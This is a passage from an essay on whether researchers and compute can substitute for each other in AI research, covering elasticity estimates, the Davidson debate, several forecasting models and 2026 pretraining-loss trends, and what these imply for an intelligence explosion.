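In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 has a standard error of 0.18, so it is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Ten times as many researchers with the same compute would make progress 4.6 times as fast if a is 0.5 and σ is 2.58, but no faster if σ is 0.

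The estimates in the first column are less certain than they look. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently gives a σ of 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements rather than strong substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67 and is also compatible with a σ below 1. Much of the evidence for easy substitution therefore comes from before 2020, when labs were smaller and DeepMind was still concentrating on games.

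The last row uses only the part of AI wages that moves with the general level of skilled wages where each lab is based, because compute budgets may raise pay and a lab's own budget should hardly affect that part. This barely changes the results, perhaps partly because the price of compute fell so steeply that it accounts for most of the movement in w/r. The data also end before the offers of 2025, and Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with the salaries of "level III" scientists, not stars. Their estimates therefore avoid the worst distortions in pay but are of little use for understanding the most expensive researchers.

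### Why the definition reverses the answer

Compute has become much cheaper, but the largest training runs have grown so fast that an experiment a fixed fraction of their size costs far more than it used to. To see how this changes the estimate for the invented lab, suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as the lab's largest run, and that those runs grew 1,000-fold over the ten years.

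| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a researcher | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Price of a unit of compute | $1 | $0.10 |
| Research compute | 10 million units | 10 billion units |
| Compute for one experiment | 100,000 units | 100 million units |
| Cost of one experiment | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Number of experiments | 100 | 100 |

The lab's spending on research compute rose from $10 million to $1 billion, and its spending on staff rose from $50 million to $1 billion. If K is compute, the lab spent a growing share of its budget on an input that was getting cheaper, as we would expect if compute and researchers were substitutes, and σ is 1.5. If K is the number of experiments, the lab spent a growing share on an input that was getting more expensive. If it could easily have used researchers instead, it would have cut back on experiments, so the two inputs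 look like complements. The number of experiments per researcher fell 10-fold while the wage fell 50-fold relative to the cost of an experiment, which gives a σ of about 0.6.

This lab ran the same number of experiments at the start and the end. This is also true of Whitfill and Wu's data, because research compute is always a third of training compute. They warn that if the real ratio has changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

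In the example, if the lab had started with 1,000 experiments instead of 100 and everything else in the table had stayed the same, both results would reverse. The version with compute would give 0.77, and the version with experiments would give 1.18. The 27-fold gap between The Information's ratio and Epoch AI's would not distort the estimates if it were the same every year, but nobody has published enough data to tell whether it was.

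Whitfill and Wu see merit in both versions. The first has better data, but they argue that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, which in fact changed completely. This test is weaker than it sounds because they calculated research compute from training compute, so the variable they added is already part of what the equation is meant to explain.

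Both versions also leave out the possibility that good researchers can learn more from small experiments. If a lab can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their formula but treat it as fixed. It probably depends on research taste, so a lab that hires people with better taste may in effect get more experiments from the same chips. Their L is the number of researchers, so their estimates can't show whether a few exceptional people replace compute better than many ordinary ones.

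### The argument over past growth

Forecasters had already argued about which definition to use. In April 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The paper responded to Epoch AI, which had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American factories by the economists Oberfield and Raval. This value corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and limits progress to about six times its present pace. A later version of the factory study puts σ between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which would lower the limit further.

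Davidson doubted that estimates from factories apply to AI research. They usually come from data where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas forecasters want to know what happens when labour grows a thousandfold or more, and they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find easier substitution, perhaps because people invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. An AI lab has options that a washing-machine factory lacks, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. Davidson thought it implausible that the limit was below ten times the present pace, and settled on a ρ between −0.2 and 0.

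The factory data cover a narrow range, which is a good reason to distrust any number taken from them, whichever side it supports. The argument that the limit must be above ten is weaker. It relies on conversations with researchers and on Davidson's own list of things that abundant labour could do, so it is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

One critic, commenting on the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, thought he had conceded too much to the view that compute limits progress. The critic estimated that since AlexNet in 2012, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown by three or perhaps four. If the two were strong complements, the critic argued, one of them should have become almost useless.

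If ρ is −0.4 and both inputs have equal influence today, then in 2012 1% more compute would have sped up progress by almost 1%, and 1% more labour by only 0.01–0.02%, so extra colleagues would have barely helped AlexNet's creators. If the two inputs had equal influence in 2012 instead, more chips would barely help now. The critic found both conclusions hard to believe, and pointed out that if compute and labour were strong complements, labs should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper.

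Another reply, apparently from Whitfill or Wu, objected that growth in compute and labour is not enough to estimate σ. Compute became far cheaper relative to labour over the same years, so labs would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. This objection is correct, but it is not enough to support the strongly complementary model. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for prices, the version with compute still suggested that the two inputs are substitutes in most of their checks.

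### Pay as evidence of balance

The critic also questioned the assumption that both inputs have equal influence today. In a hypothetical world with today's chips, the only AI researcher is Bob, an average lab employee who thinks ten times more slowly than other people. Someone in that world could set a to 0.5 and conclude that even billions of brilliant researchers would make progress only about six times as fast. Real labs are obviously much more than six times as fast as Bob, so the formula gives nonsense if it assumes equal influence at a starting point where that isn't true.

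Davidson replied that in Bob's world a lab would have no use for more chips, so nobody there would set a to 0.5. Davidson argued that both inputs are clearly valuable in the real world, since researchers ask for more compute and "top talent has very high salaries, reflecting large marginal value-add".

Other readers disputed this use of pay. One answered that salaries were not that high, and suggested that pay may exaggerate what a researcher adds to progress, because famous researchers are partly valuable for impressing investors, who cannot judge talent, and because a small lead in AI can bring a large profit. After Meta's hiring drive, someone added that salaries had become high, at least at Meta, where they were within a factor of ten of spending on compute. According to another comment, Meta might not be behaving rationally, so its salaries may not show much.

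High salaries rule out the possibility that chips are so scarce that researchers are useless. But they cannot show that a is 0.5, because a few people can earn enormous sums even if labour as a whole has much less influence than compute. Total spending is a better guide, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) used it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to estimate compute's influence at about 0.67, with a range of 0.59 to 0.75.

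### Near-frontier experiments and slow-thinking aliens

Davidson found the argument from past growth "pretty compelling" against the simple version of the model, and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thought the argument was much weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which he defined as those using 1% of the compute of the largest training run.

Davidson guessed that the number of experiments had fallen slightly over a decade, because labs had expanded their largest runs faster than their total compute. He estimated that labour had grown about 100-fold over the same period, or 10-fold after allowing for duplicated work and the lower quality of later recruits. If both inputs had equal influence at the start, ρ is −0.4 and the number of experiments stayed constant, then 10-fold growth in labour would have reduced its influence from 0.5 to 0.28. Experiments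 would now matter more than people, but hiring would still be worthwhile, which is roughly what we see. This version also explains why labs spend so much more on compute, since they have to buy more just to keep the number of experiments steady.

However, Davidson's own essay contains an argument against this version. If near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck and had become scarcer, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years, and it had not. One reader answered that the number of experiments need not have fallen at each lab. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. This is the same gap in the data that weakens Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

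The critic's original comment also included a thought experiment about a company with all of OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens. The aliens think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The critic expected this company to be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI, and argued that, by symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster and were all as good as OpenAI's best should be at least ten times faster. It would be surprising, on this view, if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level OpenAI has reached. A later Forethought paper credits Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland with exploring a similar case, a lab with fewer and slower researchers.

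Davidson answered that if near-frontier experiments and labour are strong complements, the aliens would have more compute than they could write code for and would never ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, so they are not in the aliens' position. Human labour might then happen to be useful up to roughly its present level and not far beyond. But Davidson also admitted that extra compute would probably help the aliens, who could use it to search automatically through many designs or run every test at full scale. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence with a vast number of trials and almost no thought. He considered the alien example probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a fatal one.

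The weakest part of the critic's argument is the assumption of symmetry. When two inputs are complements, by definition, cutting one slows progress by a larger factor than increasing it by the same proportion speeds progress up. If ρ is −0.4 and a is 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour makes progress 4.1 times slower, while a tenfold increase makes it only 2.4 times faster. The slowdown and speedup are equal only when ρ is 0, so a critic who assumes symmetry has already assumed how easily researchers can replace compute.

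Labs can choose their budgets to keep researchers and compute in balance, so it is also less of a coincidence than it seems that both matter at the present level. The aliens are an unusual case because they have OpenAI's chips without its staff. If they could choose, they would buy fewer chips and hire more aliens. Davidson's stronger point is that extra compute would help even them. This suggests that chips can replace some thinking, which would be impossible if σ were 0.

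### What researchers' guesses imply

A survey in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) provides another rough way to estimate ρ. Five researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if a lab could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour with the same compute. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Assuming that better software accounts for half of AI progress, Forethought converted the mean to a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the result was 28-fold.

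With a at 0.5, the first figure corresponds to a ρ of −0.2 and the second to a ρ just below 0. These values match the ends of Davidson's preferred range, but they rest on five people's guesses about a situation nobody has experienced, and the result changed almost threefold depending on how they answered the question. With a at 0.66, ρ must be above 0 for 900 times the labour to produce a 28-fold speed-up.

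In a different set of interviews, conducted for the forecast *AI 2027*, researchers estimated that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. If the rate of progress is proportional to compute raised to a fixed power, this implies a power of about 0.2, compared with the 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess about the Gemini programme. The estimates may differ because a researcher who loses compute can still learn from the experiments of colleagues who keep theirs, which isn't possible when the whole lab loses compute.

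### Better evidence

Whitfill and Wu planned to follow their estimate with randomised trials. A year later, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), they and seven co-authors described the earlier findings as inconclusive. They cited poor data and uncertainty about whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow, the question on which the two versions differ. No better estimate seems to have appeared since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that compute is a strong complement to research labour.

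Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like labs to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would remove the problem that pay and compute budgets influence each other, but it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Ho and Whitfill also suggest giving researchers random compute budgets, as well as testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The second test would help show whether near-frontier experiments are necessary, but only a company that can afford a frontier run could complete it.

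The easiest proposal to carry out is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate a, the present influence of each input, but could hardly determine ρ, because managers would have to distinguish a 40% speed-up from a 41% one. Trials have the same problem unless they vary labour or compute by much more than a factor of two.

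Newer staffing and spending records alone will not fill the gap. Whitfill and Wu could use headcount to measure research labour because AI contributed little to research before 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anyone repeating the estimate with current data would have to count some of a lab's chips as research labour, and no lab has published how many.

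## What the evidence implies for forecasts of AI progress

Nobody has a good measurement of how far researchers and compute can replace each other, so forecasters have to assume an answer. The assumption matters most in forecasts of the period when AI systems do most of a frontier lab's research.

### Three scenarios

Suppose AI multiplies a lab's research labour by 100 in a year, while its experiment compute triples. (The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.) If experiment compute is the only limit, progress becomes three times as fast, as it would have without the extra labour. If research labour is the only limit, progress becomes 100 times as fast. If the two combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, progress becomes about 17 times as fast.

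A forecaster who thinks experiment compute is the limit should watch chip factories, power supplies and investors. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and on this view each cancellation slows AI research. Progress could still accelerate, because better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, but this loop takes years because it depends on construction.

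If skilled thought limits progress, AI systems that do research well enough could speed it up sharply on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That is fast improvement, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and a model that usually makes better choices than a colleague may still be worse than the best researchers at judging what to work on next year.

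If a shortage of experience with large training runs limits AI progress, the forecast depends on whether AI systems can acquire that experience from a lab's records. Labs can keep the code, settings and results of their experiments, including the failed ones, and staff messages about them. An AI system could read far more of these records than any new employee, and the lab could then run many copies of it. If the system learned from the records what only a few people now know, that experience would no longer be scarce. Labs would then have less need to pay for experienced researchers, and they would have more reason to protect their records.

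But the records have gaps. People seldom write down why they distrusted a result, and a lab has few records of its largest runs because it has done few of them. An AI system that knew only smaller runs might, like a person, be unprepared for larger ones. If so, it would gain experience only as fast as labs completed new runs, and compute would again limit the pace of progress.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

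AI Futures (2025), the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published a model in December 2025 that includes coding, experiment compute and research taste. It starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The forecasters extrapolate the trend in this measure to guess when AI could replace a lab's entire coding staff.

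Automated coding speeds up research at first, because the lab can set up experiments faster. The benefit then shrinks as the lab runs out of compute for them. The pace after that depends mainly on research taste, which determines how much the lab learns from each experiment. In the fastest simulations, better AI has better taste, which produces still better AI, and each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity.

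Whether a taste-only singularity happens depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next one 1.5 times as hard, and the first takes six months. If AI's taste improves 1.8-fold with each doubling, each one takes 17% less time than the last, and ten take two and a half years. If taste improves only 1.2-fold, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and ten take almost 17 years. Under the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, the chance of a taste-only singularity is 38%.

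Forecasts of fast progress depend on the assumption that research taste multiplies the value of experiments. Under this assumption, doubling the quality of taste helps as much as doubling the number of experiments, however good the taste already is, so a shortage of compute slows progress but never caps it. If there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed set of experiments, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research stops when AI reaches that limit.

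The forecasters adjust the model's output using their own judgment. Lifland moved the model's median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Lifland also raised the chance of then reaching superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task) within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because labs with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, and partly because AI might speed up chip design and production. Both reasons are guesses that compute will limit progress less than the model implies.

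A simpler model suggests that rapid progress doesn't require superhuman taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. If compute and algorithmic progress keep growing at current rates, its median forecast is that AI will do over 99% of AI research by late 2032. Most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. A long shortage of chips or money would slow the growth in compute and delay these results.

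### When does progress sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and compute stayed fixed. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms ten times as efficient raises the score by about 15 points.

Suppose a new model scores one point higher than the last and makes a lab's research 15% more productive. Under the calibration, 15% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one more point. Each point then produces another, and progress can sustain itself. If a point raises research productivity by less than 15%, each gain is smaller than the last and the effect gradually fades.

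To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

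The average could still hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have averaged 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold. The paper reports that the effect has been growing and therefore doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The 15% threshold is even less certain than the 9%. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Changing only the growth in efficiency gives:

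| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues cite published estimates for all three rates. At the highest rate, the 9% would already be enough for progress to sustain itself. Their conclusion that it does not yet do so therefore depends largely on their choosing threefold growth.

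The paper also separates several possible bottlenecks that could each weaken the loop: human labour, experiment compute, the compute that runs AI researchers, training compute and data. A lab could fix one shortage and run into another. Suppose a model's training cost is split equally between two processes, and AI learns to make only one of them cheaper. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the total cost by 45%, but no improvement, however large, can cut it by more than 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls on the part that AI cannot improve.

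Training compute could cause a similar stall if new algorithms work well only in large models. Studies of past progress have found that new algorithms bring larger gains at large scale, which suggests that AI researchers might discover good methods and then have to wait for enough chips to use them. But labs have been building ever larger models, so they have had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones, and AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a much stronger incentive to find them.

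### More researchers or better researchers

Standard models of innovation imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli calls this implausible, an objection that bears directly on researcher pay. Tadepalli instead treats certain tasks as impossible for AI systems, however many copies a lab runs.

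AI therefore has to become both more capable, so that it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone means that a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving more than fast enough for a software-only intelligence explosion, while efficiency is borderline. The efficiency test divides yearly growth in efficiency by yearly growth in research labour, both in natural logarithms:

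0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

A result above 1 passes. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. Using only the lowest would give a result of 0.1, and using only the highest would give 1.36, so whether the result passes depends on which estimate is used. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. It occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

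Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the figure describes what might happen if AI researchers never had to wait for an experiment. Adding a compute limit could only make an explosion harder. But the model also treats AI with better taste than any person as merely more efficient, so it leaves out the kind of explosion that AI Futures thinks most likely.

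| Model | Assumption that carries the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | Better taste keeps extracting more from the same experiments | Ranges from superintelligence within months of automating research to a loop that fizzles out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Algorithms triple in efficiency each year while research effort triples | Progress does not yet sustain itself, but might soon |
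| Tadepalli | Experiments never limit progress, and efficiency grows at 0.92 a year | An explosion in 49% of cases |

None of these models uses star researchers' pay as an input. To use it, a forecaster would first have to decide how much of the pay gap reflects ability.

### From a pay gap to a forecast

Suppose a lab could replace its whole research staff with AI copies of its best researcher. If that researcher earns 100 times as much as an average one and is 100 times as good, the lab gains 100 times as much effective labour. If progress is a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and compute equally, it becomes ten times as fast. If the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap and the best researcher is only 25% better than average, progress becomes 12% faster.

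The 100-fold gap is also the wrong comparison because it compares superstars with university postdocs, whereas the copies would replace the superstars' colleagues at frontier labs. Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that superstars earn over ten times as much as most of those colleagues. Even if pay were exactly proportional to ability, copying the star would give the lab roughly ten times as much effective labour and make progress about three times as fast.

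Ho doubts that the wider argument for an intelligence explosion depends much on this. One reason to agree is that a lab could run huge numbers of AI researchers at high speed, so even average ones would add an enormous amount of labour. AI could also become better than the best human researcher.

If many average human researchers are a poor replacement for a few excellent ones, as the superstar effect requires, the same may be true of AI systems, which would weaken the argument from numbers. A million average systems could repeat each other's ideas and compete for the same chips. A small gap in ability could then matter a great deal, because adding more average systems would not make up for it.

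Ability gaps matter more directly in the AI Futures Model, which defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one whose lead over a lab's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. If the best human is only slightly better than the median, a system could meet this definition and still speed up research only modestly. Ho's doubt is therefore more convincing for forecasts based on large numbers of AI workers than for those based on taste. Pay does not measure the size of the gap in either case.

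### Why did pretraining loss fall faster in 2026?

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any post-training. Labs rarely publish it, but in November 2026 *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

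*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70. At the new pace, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to that range in five or six months.

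Whether growth in compute alone could explain the change depends on how fast compute was already growing. As a rough approximation, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount, so making the loss fall seven times as fast would require raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, close to the industry's long-run trend, it would have had to start growing about 16,000-fold a year (4⁷), which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have had to grow 17-fold (1.5⁷), which a rich company might manage once. In practice, each tenfold increase tends to lower the loss by less than the one before, so compute would have to grow even faster than these figures.

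Compute alone is therefore a plausible explanation only if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stopped growing before 2026. Some evidence suggests that it had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning.

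gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that the later fall was a backlog clearing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research in a model code-named Spud in about March 2026, and used spare compute to train larger models soon afterwards. Greg Brockman also described Spud as two years of research coming together.

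The figures for the oldest models support this explanation. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, long before AI could do much research, so sudden drops are possible without AI doing much research. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 took roughly three and a half years, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is only twice the pace that Cotra and Denain found for 2022–2025.

The measurement may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way OpenAI began dividing text into tokens with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer tokens tend to be longer and so harder to predict, which could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. OpenAI also says that the set of test text is small.

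As Mowshowitz notes, a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025, most of which METR credits to AI assistance. AI may well have contributed to OpenAI's fall in loss too, but the seven-fold figure is weak evidence for this because so much else changed at once. The forecast for 2027 depends on the explanation. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once it has used up the spare compute and old ideas, whereas if AI caused most of the fall, it should continue or steepen.

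Loss is also an incomplete guide to what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among freely downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of such models. If that holds for the leading labs, about half of the progress would continue even if pretraining slowed, and a forecast based on loss alone would miss that half.

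### What the forecasters expect

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in the essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

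Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can measure whether they have succeeded. A critic, Cindy Wu, had argued that turning a vague goal into a measurable one is most of the work. Patel replies that pretraining loss is already such a measure, and suggests others, such as how quickly an AI system masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that breakthroughs tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. For example, Google researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for images.

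Wu also objected that progress needs new data, which AI cannot simply automate. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered text and generated synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without being experts in its subject matter. AI systems that are good at machine learning research could therefore improve the data as well.

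AI research differs from mathematics mainly in that it has to wait for experiments, and Patel's reply to Wu does not address this. A lab can measure the loss, but measuring it at full scale may require a large training run. Patel's forecast therefore depends on small experiments being reliable enough, or on compute growing quickly enough, that AI researchers rarely have to wait.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly in how much they believed AI could improve rapidly with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. An explosion would require AI to keep finding better ways to use the same resources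 through many tenfold gains, and Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up after that, probably by a lot, and to remove current weaknesses such as the huge amount of data that models need to learn. On this view, a shortage of data or experience is a problem that AI researchers would soon solve.

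Views about compute could account for the whole gap between 20% and 50%. Suppose two people both think there is an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research in time. One thinks there is a 65% chance that the automated researchers could then make very rapid progress on the available chips, which gives an overall chance of 52%. The other thinks that chance is only 25%, perhaps because the researchers would have to wait for experiments, which gives 20%. These figures are invented, and Erdil also expects automation much later than Kokotajlo does. Although Erdil doubts there will be a software-only explosion, his median date for full automation of work is still 2040, about 15 years away.
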